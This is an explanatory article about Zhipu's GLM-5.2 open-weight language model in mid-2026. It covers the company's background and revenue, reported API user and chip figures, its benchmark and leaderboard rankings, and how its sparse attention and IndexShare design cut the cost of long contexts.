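# GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's API platform in mid-2026: benchmark rankings, user numbers and Chinese AI chips

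## What are Zhipu and GLM-5.2, and what was reported in August 2026?

GLM-5.2 is the Beijing company Zhipu's large language model, a program that reads and writes text and code. Zhipu released it in June 2026, mainly for long programming jobs, and let anyone download it for free. That summer it led several rankings of freely downloadable models. In August, news outlets reported that Zhipu's developer platform had nearly 7 million registered users and that the company had switched on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips to keep up with demand.

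### The company

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, professors of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019. The company grew out of the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The reporter Song Jing (宋婧) traced its General Language Models (GLM) back to AMiner, the founding team's earlier platform for searching scientific research. The Indian Express reports that Zhipu has strong backing from the Chinese government. By July 2025 the company had raised more than 16 billion yuan (over 2 billion dollars) in 16 funding rounds. Its investors included the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan.

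On 8 January 2026, Zhipu became the first developer of large language models to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Its market value briefly topped HK$1 trillion in June, after GLM-5.2 came out.

The company appears in the press under several names. "Zhipu" is short for its Chinese name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. It has used the brand Z.ai outside China since July 2025. Its English name on the stock exchange was Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd.

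Zhipu's business has changed a good deal in a short time. Song reported that in the first half of 2025 it earned 84.8% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, mostly for banks, state-owned enterprises and others with strict rules about their data. Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park that counts Zhipu among its companies, still described that sort of business in its press release on the listing: risk control for finance, image analysis for medicine and tailored teaching for schools. It also mentioned an open API platform. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive the answers. The provider usually charges by the token, a chunk of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes.

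A year later, the API platform brought in most of Zhipu's revenue. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts revenue from the "open platform and API" at 825 million yuan out of 954 million, or 86.5%, up from 15.2% in the same months of 2025. Zhipu also sells the Coding Plan, a fixed-price subscription for using GLM models in coding tools. The company lost 2.07 billion yuan in the half-year and spent 2.13 billion on research and development, more than twice its revenue. It is also small next to American rivals such as Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Zhipu's half-year revenue was about 142 million dollars, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than 65 billion dollars a year by the end of July, by The Standard's figures.

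### What kind of model GLM-5.2 is

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets those numbers. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training takes a large amount of computing before release, whereas inference takes some every time anybody uses the model, so a company whose customers multiply needs more chips even if it never trains another model.

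GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion for any one token, according to Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters. They make up a little over 5% of the total, so GLM-5.2 does far less arithmetic per token than its full size would suggest. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Zhipu gives the rule of thumb that how much a model can memorise depends on its total parameters, while how deeply it can reason depends on its active parameters and number of layers.

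This saves arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may be used for the next token and so all of them must be kept loaded. Zhipu publishes a version that stores each parameter in 16 bits, which takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and an 8-bit version about half that size. Both are far too large for an ordinary computer's memory.

Some accounts, including The Indian Express, give the size as 753 billion parameters, about 1% higher, without explaining the extra 9 billion. The higher count may include an additional layer that GLM-5.2 uses to predict several tokens ahead, but Zhipu's model page does not make clear whether it does.

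GLM-5.2 has a context window of 1 million tokens, which means it can take into account very roughly 750,000 English words at once. The previous model, GLM-5.1, had a window of about 200,000 tokens. Few people type requests long enough to fill such a window, but it fills up quickly when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a terminal (where programmers type commands). A coding agent may open dozens of files, run the program, read the error messages, change something and run it again. All of that goes into the context, and the model can no longer use whatever doesn't fit unless other software keeps a summary.

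Users can also choose how long GLM-5.2 reasons before it answers. They can set its effort to "high" or "max", or turn reasoning off. The default is "max", which Zhipu recommends for reproducing its benchmark scores.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that Zhipu has put its weights, or trained parameters, online for anyone to download and run. They come under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets people use, alter and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Most of the leading American models are closed, so customers can reach them only through services that their makers control or approve. Someone who wants to use GLM-5.2 can pay Zhipu for access, pay another company that hosts the model, or run it on their own hardware and pay Zhipu nothing.

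### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February 2026. It was about twice the size of GLM-4.5, Zhipu's July 2025 model, which had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Zhipu also increased the training text for the first and longest stage from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. It aimed GLM-5 at large software projects and multi-step agent tasks, and compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025.

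Zhipu released GLM-5.1 to subscribers in late March and published its weights on 7 April. Zhipu says GLM-5 and its predecessors tended to apply familiar techniques, make some quick gains and then stop improving, even with more time. According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5.1 could keep improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls.

GLM-5.2 also came out in stages. Zhipu announced it on 13 June for all Coding Plan subscribers, with API access due the following week, the South China Morning Post reported. The weights went online on 16 June. The timing was good for a Chinese alternative, because Anthropic had just suspended access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive. Zhipu's subscription also cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Developers quickly praised the model. Matt Velloso, a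 former vice president at Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, spent a day with it and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver". The Indian Express collected his comment and several others like it.

All three models are the same size, with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. Any gains GLM-5.2 made over GLM-5 came from further training and from changes in how it handles long texts.

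GLM-5.2 was Zhipu's flagship for about two months. On 14 August, GLM-5.3 replaced it, with the same architecture and size but more training on long tasks. Lianhe Zaobao's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍* reports that on 26 August Zhipu revealed that an anonymous model then topping the usage charts was its own GLM-5.3-Flash. That model is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and sells at a tenth of the price. Amplifying's *ZCode* (2026), an entry in a tracker of coding agents, names GLM-5.4 as the model behind Zhipu's own coding program, so that version was apparently out by late November.

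### The August report

The figures for users and chips were published a few days before GLM-5.3 appeared, when GLM-5.2 was still Zhipu's best model. TechNode, an English-language news site about Chinese technology, reported them in a two-paragraph item on 12 August, crediting the Chinese business publication LatePost. It said that Zhipu's "MaaS open platform" (MaaS stands for "model as a service"), where developers sign up to use Zhipu's models through the API, had nearly 7 million registered API users, about 2 million more than in early July. It also said that Zhipu had "newly activated more than 50,000 domestically developed AI chips" to meet rising demand for inference, and that the Coding Plan, which Zhipu had previously restricted, went on open sale on 31 July after a price rise.

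A Chinese version had circulated a day earlier. ITBear's *智谱API用户近700万增长迅猛，启用超5万国产算力芯片应对推理需求* (2026), dated 11 August, has the same two headline numbers but attributes them only to "industry news", and gives its source as "the internet". It includes some details that the English item lacks:

- Among the platform's users were 23,000 enterprise customers.
- ZCode, Zhipu's coding program, had passed a million users within a month of its launch.
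- Someone in the investment world put Zhipu's annualised recurring revenue (current revenue over a short period, multiplied up to a year) at 2 billion dollars. The company denied this, while a person close to it suggested that the true number might be higher.

The two outlets also describe the chips slightly differently. TechNode calls them "newly activated", and ITBear's headline uses a similar verb meaning "put into use", but ITBear's article refers to chips that Zhipu "has deployed", which could include older ones. Both outlets count registered API users, which means accounts on the platform, including any that are inactive or have never paid.

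Neither article attributes the two main figures to a named person or a company document. Zhipu published its own figures on 31 August in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which reports more than 7.4 million "enterprise and developer users" on the platform and describes a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips for inference. It is still unclear how many of the 7 million accounts belong to people who regularly use GLM models or pay for them. The reports also do not identify the chips or specify how much work they can do or how far they reduce Zhipu's reliance on American hardware.

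## Which leaderboards did GLM-5.2 top, and what do they measure?

In June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked first among open-weight models on most well-known leaderboards, but it led all models on almost none of them. On one web-development leaderboard, it had the highest score of any model available at the time, because Anthropic had just withdrawn Claude Fable 5, the only model above it.

| Ranking | GLM-5.2's score | Highest score | GLM-5.2's place among all models |
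|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Fifth, tied with GPT-5.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1524 | Claude Fable 5, 1818 | Behind Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, level with GPT-5.5 |
| Code Arena (web development) | 1593 | Claude Fable 5, 1654 | Second |
| Design Arena (game development) | 1368 | – | Second |
| FrontierSWE (long coding projects) | 74.4 | Claude Fable 5, 90.0 | Third |
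| PostTrainBench (training small models) | 34.3 | Sources disagree | First or second |
| SWE-Marathon (very long coding tasks) | 13 | Claude Opus 4.8, 26 | Fourth |

### How the suspension of Claude Fable 5 changed the count

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, a day before Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, because a US directive blocked foreign users.

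Fable 5's scores stayed on the leaderboards. On 16 June, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Fable 5 first in its index, with a note that nobody could currently use it, and named Claude Opus 4.8 the most intelligent available model. Anyone writing about GLM-5.2 that week therefore had to decide whether to count Fable 5. Zhipu left both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of its launch charts, so Opus 4.8 appears there as the strongest competitor.

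GLM-5.2's position among open-weight models doesn't depend on that decision. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, also concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

For this index, Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests itself and takes a weighted average of the results. Version 4.1 came out on 16 June. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51. The next open models, all from Chinese companies, were MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with 44, and Kimi K2.6 with 43.

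The company published the weights as well as most of GLM-5.2's individual results, so it is possible to work out where the 51 points come from:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | GLM-5.2's result | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other office work | 20% | 51.2 (converted from a rating of 1524) | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Carry out programming jobs in a terminal | 16% | 78 | 12.5 |
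| τ³-Bench Banking | Use software tools in a banking setting | 14% | 27 | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 12% | 40 | 4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts from many fields | 8% | 25.1 | 2.0 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 8% | 50 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 6% | 89 | 5.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 6% | 71 | 4.3 |
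| CritPt | Solve physics research problems | 6% | 21 | 1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid making up answers | 4% | 71.9 | 2.9 |

The model works as an agent in the first three tests, which make up half of the index, so the index suits a model that Zhipu trained mainly for long agent tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, and nearly 5 of those points came from gains on Terminal-Bench (16 points) and the banking test (15 points). Its knowledge of facts hardly changed, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience going from 24.2% to 25.1%.

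GLM-5.2 led the next open models by 7 points, more than the 5 points separating it from Opus 4.8. But the score is an average, so another model could also reach 51 with much better factual knowledge and much worse programming, and it would be a worse choice for a coding agent.

Outlets ranked this result differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* (2026) lists four models above it: Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56), GPT-5.5 (55) and Opus 4.7 (54). That puts GLM-5.2 fifth, tied with GPT-5.4, or fourth without Fable 5, which nobody could use. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks it third among available models, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That ranking requires excluding Opus 4.7 too, although Anthropic was still selling it. GLM-5.2 also places third if you count companies instead of models, because Anthropic and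 OpenAI made every model above it.

By a simple count, GLM-5.2 ranked fifth on the index among all the models tested and fourth among those available. Shen wrote that it was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Code Arena's web-development ranking supports that claim better than the index does, because GLM-5.2 came second there with Fable 5 included.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that checks some of the index's answers and issued the scores as version 4.1.1, with most models moving by less than a point. According to Willison's *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*, GLM-5.2 had risen to 53 by 17 August. The new checker may explain part of that rise. A newer version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had also reached 53, and Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, had 52. GLM-5.2 had been the sole leader among open models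 for about two months at most.

The current version, 5.0.1, uses a largely different set of tests, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Office projects, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of it. A score of 51 from June cannot be compared with a score from this version.

### GDPval-AA v2 and what an Elo rating means

Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, which has the largest weight in index v4.1. The tasks come from GDPval, a dataset that OpenAI built with people who work in the industries concerned. GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. The model gets a terminal and web access, and has to produce work that an employee would hand in, such as a report, slide deck or spreadsheet. Version 2 raised the limit from 100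 to 250 turns per task.

Because a slide deck has no answer key, an AI judge compares what two models produced for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro did all the judging in the first version. Version 2 rotates between several leading models, which should reduce the effect of any one judge's preferences on the ranking. However, the AI judges may share preferences that a human manager would not.

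Artificial Analysis then turns all these wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has the rating $R_B$, the share of comparisons that A should win, with a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

At launch, GLM-5.2 scored 1524 and GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 1514. A 10-point lead predicts that GLM-5.2 wins about 51% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 (1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) ≈ 0.514). Artificial Analysis called the two models "effectively level".

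Larger gaps mean more. Aigazine's *GLM-4.7 hits 1224 ELO* translated an earlier model's 170-point lead over its predecessor into a win rate of about 73%. For GLM-5.2, the formula gives these predictions:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Predicted win rate for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1328 | 76% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1418 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1514 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 34% |
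| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 16% |

The ratings for the two Claude models are from 16 June, the day before GLM-5.2's result, so those two rows are approximate. Even so, GLM-5.2 was clearly behind Opus 4.8 and clearly ahead of the other open models.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. In version 2, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000. Taken literally, GLM-5.2's rating of 1524 implies that AI judges comparing finished files from self-contained tasks would prefer its work to a human professional's 95% of the time. Employees also have to find out what the client wants and deal with changes partway through. The test measures neither, because the agent cannot talk to the user.

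A model's rating can also change when the model itself hasn't. GPT-5.5 was rated 1531 on 16 June and 1514 a day later. New models had joined the comparisons, and each new result can shift the ratings of existing models. The 17-point drop was larger than GLM-5.2's lead. If GPT-5.5 had kept its earlier rating, GLM-5.2 would have ranked just behind it, with just as small a difference in quality.

This lead adds almost nothing to the index score. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and then applies the 20% weight, according to its *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so ten rating points add a tenth of an index point.

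GDPval-AA is now at version 2.1, which uses a new scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866, but this can't be compared directly with GLM-5.2's June score, which was on a different scale. The main index no longer includes GDPval-AA. AA-Briefcase, a newer test of long office projects, now has the most weight in its category in that index. In June, GLM-5.2 came third in an early version of AA-Briefcase with 1,266 points, behind Fable 5 (1,587) and Opus 4.8 (1,356).

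### Rankings by human vote

Code Arena is part of Arena, a website where people compare AI models' outputs and vote for the one they prefer. Its web-development board covers "front-end web development tasks, including agentic coding workflows" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The front end is the part of a website that visitors see and click on. Arena converts the votes into Elo-style ratings.

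GLM-5.2 ranked second among all models on this leaderboard, the strongest of its launch results. It had 1,593 points to Fable 5's 1,654, a gap that predicts GLM-5.2 would win about 41% of matchups between the two. It ranked above every version of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, and with Fable 5 suspended, it was first among available models, open or closed. Willison found the result impressive because GLM-5.2 cannot take images as input, so it writes the code for a page without being able to look at the page.

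People voting on web pages favor those that make a good first impression, which matters far more for a landing page than for a payment system. GLM-5.2 ranked lower on Arena's other leaderboards, placing 25th for text conversations and 10th for agents by Mowshowitz's count. This is partly because Arena lists variants of the same model separately, so a handful of Claude and GPT models can fill many places.

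Design Arena is a different site, with separate boards for different kinds of design work. In a post reproduced in Backlist's *@Designarena* (2026), the site ranked GLM-5.2 second for game development with a rating of 1368, six places and 29 points above GLM-5.1. It placed GLM-5.2 in the same performance band as Fable 5. A 29-point gap means that voters should prefer GLM-5.2's games to GLM-5.1's about 54% of the time, so the six-place jump mostly reflects how close together the ratings were.

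A claim that GLM-5.2 came first on Design Arena is incomplete without the name of the board. On 17 June, a model called silo led the website board with 1357 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1345, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that collects new leaderboard results.

### FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon

Zhipu's launch announcement focused on three tests of work that takes hours. One of them, FrontierSWE, consists of open-ended engineering projects that take from a few hours to dozens of hours. GLM-5.2 scored 74.4, one point behind Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Including Fable 5, which scored 90.0, GLM-5.2 ranked third.

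The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* gives this score as 74.4 percent, which is easy to misread as the share of projects GLM-5.2 completed. FrontierSWE's figure is a "dominance" score, which compares a model's work with that of the other models on the same projects. A model could in principle score high while failing most of the projects, if its rivals did worse. As with Elo ratings, the score also depends on which models are included, so adding several stronger models can lower the score of every model below them.

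SWE-Marathon tests coding agents on realistic tasks in existing codebases, with a very long time limit. The score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes from start to finish on its first attempt. The tasks include building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and speeding up the low-level routines that run on AI chips. Doroshenko (2026) reported in the previous day's *AI Benchmark Digest* that Opus 4.8 led with 26%. Fable 5 came second with 24%, and GLM-5.2 was fourth of 11 with 13%.

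GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are a point apart on FrontierSWE, but Opus 4.8 completes twice as many tasks on SWE-Marathon. The SWE-Marathon result is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over a whole job and come back when it is done, though even the best model failed about three-quarters of the tasks on that test.

### Was GLM-5.2 first on PostTrainBench?

PostTrainBench measures whether an AI agent can train other AI models. The agent gets a small base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and has 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip to make it as good as possible at a particular test. *PostTrainBench* (2026) uses four base models and seven tests, including competition mathematics, programming and health advice, for a total of 28 training jobs. The agent's score is based on how well its trained models do on the tests.

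*TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of training, explains that each of the seven tests counts for more if there is a smaller gap between the base models and the versions their makers trained to follow instructions. The makers' versions score about 28 points higher than the base models on GPQA, a science test, and about 84 points higher on BFCL, a test of using software functions, so a point gained on GPQA counts three times as much as a point gained on BFCL. The base models average 7.5 and the makers' versions 51.1, so GLM-5.2's score of 34.3 closes about 60% of the gap.

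The sources agree on GLM-5.2's score but not on Opus 4.8's, so they disagree about which model was ahead. Zhipu's own table put Opus 4.8 first with 37.2 and GLM-5.2 second. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* put GLM-5.2 first with 34.3, followed by Opus 4.8 with 34.1 and Fable 5 with 30.7. Mowshowitz also had GLM-5.2 first by a small margin.

Later figures reverse the order once more. *TrainExplorer*, from November, reports 32.9 for Opus 4.8 and 31.7 for GLM-5.2, with both models working inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Opus 4.8 now has three results spread over more than four points, and GLM-5.2 has two that are 2.6 points apart. Training a model involves chance, as do an agent's decisions about how to train it, so a second run can easily produce a different score. PostTrainBench's website has added standard deviations to at least one entry for which it had three runs. A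 lead of 0.2 points is too small to separate the models when scores vary this much. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 seem to have been about level, perhaps with a slight edge for Opus 4.8, which led in two of the three comparisons and by wider margins.

The software around the model made a bigger difference than the choice between those two models. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 with *TrainExplorer*'s system, which plans experiments from a library of research papers and changes one thing at a time. It scored 7.3 points lower in Claude Code.

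### Where GLM-5.2 trailed, and who ran the tests

GLM-5.2 also lost clearly on some tests in Zhipu's table. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 was about ten percentage points ahead and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about five, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.2 fell well behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Tool-Decathlon, where an agent has to combine many software tools. Doroshenko lists its score there as 48.2, eighth of 21 models. It also trailed clearly on DeepSWE, another software-engineering test. But in the same table, it nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas, also a test of tool use, and scored 99.2% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students.

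Scores that a company publishes about its own model deserve some caution, even if nobody has cheated, because the company chooses the settings, the software around the model and which tests to report. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Zhipu reported 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 85.0 for Opus 4.8 in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, while Artificial Analysis measured 78 for GLM-5.2 when it ran the test itself. Both GLM-5.2 scores are well above GLM-5.1's. The three-point difference between them is modest, but it is nearly as large as the four-point gap to Opus 4.8 that Zhipu reported.

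Artificial Analysis ran the tests behind the Intelligence Index, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase results, and Arena and Design Arena collected the votes behind their rankings. Zhipu published the broader table of coding, reasoning and tool-use scores itself, so that table is weaker evidence. It is less clear whether the FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon scores are independent. They appeared in Zhipu's launch material, and GLM-5.2 was on leaderboards for all three within days. But leaderboards and trackers often copy a developer's figures, so a matching score does not prove that anyone else repeated the test.

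Mowshowitz looked at a wider set of rankings and thought that GLM-5.2 did best on the traditional benchmarks that a developer might train towards, where it was on average about as good as Opus 4.7. It did somewhat worse on tests that are harder to train for. It placed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on LiveBench, and 16th on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Exceptions include its second place on Vending-Bench 2, where the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year.

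## How does GLM-5.2 handle a million tokens at a lower cost?

In each layer of GLM-5.2, a token draws on at most 2,048 earlier tokens, however long the text is. About a quarter of the layers search for those tokens, and the rest reuse the results. Zhipu says this sharing cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens. Memory use still grows with the length of the text, and there seems to be no independent test of how well the model works near its context limit.

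### Why long texts cost so much

GLM-5.2 passes every token through 78 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to the current one. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions. For example, when a coding model reaches a variable's name, much of the weight may go to the line that defined it.

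Ordinary attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of $L$ tokens then needs about $L^2/2$ comparisons in every layer, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens. The work grows with the square of the length, written $O(L^2)$, so a text a thousand times longer takes a million times as much work.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a selected few earlier tokens instead of all of them. GLM-5 adopted a version from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2 kept it. It works in three steps:

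1. A small extra component, the indexer, scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Attention runs as usual, but on those 2,048 tokens only.

The indexer's score for an earlier token $s$, seen from the current token $t$, is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The indexer's queries $q$ and keys $k$ are separate from those of the main attention. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long contexts, reports that the indexer in GLM-5.2 makes 32 comparisons per earlier token, each between two lists of 128 numbers. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the weights $w$ determine how much each comparison counts.

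The main attention now takes $O(Lk)$ computation per layer, with $k$ = 2,048. At the end of a million-token text, a token attends to about one in 500 of the tokens before it. But the indexer has to score all the earlier tokens to find the ones that matter, so it still takes $O(L^2)$ computation per layer. Each comparison takes little computation because the indexer uses short lists and low-precision numbers, and in a short text the total hardly matters.

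*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the two parts of a sparse attention layer took on the AI chips of the Chinese internet company Meituan. The indexer, which selects tokens, took 0.03 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of context and 0.93 milliseconds with a million. Attention on the selected tokens took about 0.10 milliseconds at every length. The indexer therefore became the slower part at around 100,000 tokens and took 90% of the total time at a million.

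Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes how the company added this method to a nearly finished model that used full attention. Zhipu first trained only the indexers, for 1,000 steps, to predict where full attention put its weight. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used for its own model.

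The same report compares sparse attention with shortcuts that take less computation, using a smaller model. One shortcut limits half the layers to the most recent tokens, in a fixed alternating pattern. It lowered the model's score on RULER, a test of finding and tracking items in long texts, from 75 to 45 at 128,000 tokens, even after further training. DeepSeek's method loses information when the indexer ranks tokens badly, because a token outside the top 2,048 contributes nothing to that layer. The report therefore goes too far in calling the method "lossless by construction" on the grounds that the indexer can select any token, however far back. In Zhipu's own comparison at 128,000 tokens, the sparse model scored higher than the full-attention model on one question-answering test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents (63.0 against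 66.3). The two were close overall, and Zhipu estimates that the sparse model needed about half the computation.

### IndexShare: one search for four layers

Every layer in GLM-5 runs its own indexer, while in GLM-5.2 one layer runs an indexer and the next three reuse its list of selected tokens. Zhipu calls this IndexShare. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the layers share only the list. Each still computes its own queries and attention weights, so two layers can take quite different information from the same 2,048 tokens.

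The pattern has a few exceptions near the start of the model. *LongStraw* reports that 21 of the 78 layers have an indexer and 57 reuse another layer's selection, which removes 73% of the indexers.

The idea comes from research by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 768 texts of 200,000 tokens through a model with 30 billion parameters and 47 layers, and recorded which tokens each indexer selected. Neighbouring layers shared 70% to 100% of their selections. Early and late layers shared 40% or less, so a single list would not work for the whole model.

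They then removed indexers and measured the average score on five long-context tests. In some versions, they kept indexers at regular intervals. In others, a search program went through the indexers one at a time, each time removing the one whose absence harmed the model's predictions least.

| Model and method | All indexers | Half kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model, regular intervals, no retraining | 50.2 | 47.4 | 43.0 |
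| 30B model, chosen by search, no retraining | 50.2 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| 30B model, regular intervals, retrained | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5, regular intervals, no retraining | 78.4 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| GLM-5, chosen by search, no retraining | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.0 |

Simply deleting three out of four indexers makes the model noticeably worse. Most of GLM-5's decline came from GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows links through a large network described in the text. Its score there fell from 92.7 to 74.9. Carefully choosing which layers keep their indexers prevents nearly all of the decline, and so does retraining. In the retrained version, each remaining indexer learns to match the attention patterns of all the layers it serves, which Bai and colleagues prove is equivalent to learning the average of those patterns.

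Overlap between lists turned out to be a poor guide to which indexers a model can do without. Two lists can agree on nearly every token and still differ on the one that a later layer needs. Bai and colleagues also tried choosing the layers whose attention output changed least when they reused another layer's list, but this worked no better than choosing layers at regular intervals.

GLM-5.2 keeps its indexers at regular intervals, and Zhipu trained it with the sharing in place, on sequences of 128,000 tokens. The closest match in the table is therefore the retrained 30B model, which lost 0.4 points. Bai and colleagues hadn't yet tried retraining a model of GLM-5's size, and they tested only up to 200,000 tokens.

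### Where the factor of 2.9 comes from

Zhipu's code repository, *GLM 5*, gives the saving from IndexShare as 2.9 times fewer operations per token at a million tokens of context. From this it is possible to infer how much of the work the indexers had been doing. Let $f$ be their share of all the arithmetic before sharing. If sharing removes three quarters of that share and leaves everything else alone, the total falls from 1 to $1 - 0.75f$, so

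$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.75f} = 2.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.87$$

The indexers, which DeepSeek designed to need little computation, would have accounted for about 87% of the arithmetic at a million tokens. This is an inference, not a figure from Zhipu. It assumes that Zhipu counted all the arithmetic and changed nothing else in it.

A calculation from the model's published dimensions gives nearly the same result. In each layer, an indexer compares one token with a million others, 32 times each, using lists of 128 numbers. This takes about 8.6 billion operations per layer, or 670 billion across 78 layers. The 40 billion active parameters need roughly 80 billion operations per token, at two operations per parameter, and attention on the selected tokens adds perhaps 20 billion. The indexers therefore account for 670 billion of the 770 billion operations, again 87%.

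Only the indexers' work grows with the context, so the saving depends heavily on its length. Scaling down from the million-token figure gives these estimates:

| Tokens in context | Indexers' share before sharing | Reduction in arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 18% | 1.2 times |
| 128,000 | 46% | 1.5 times |
| 512,000 | 78% | 2.4 times |
| 1 million | 87% | 2.9 times |

IndexShare helps a lot in long sessions, such as when a coding agent has been opening files for hours, but barely helps with short questions.

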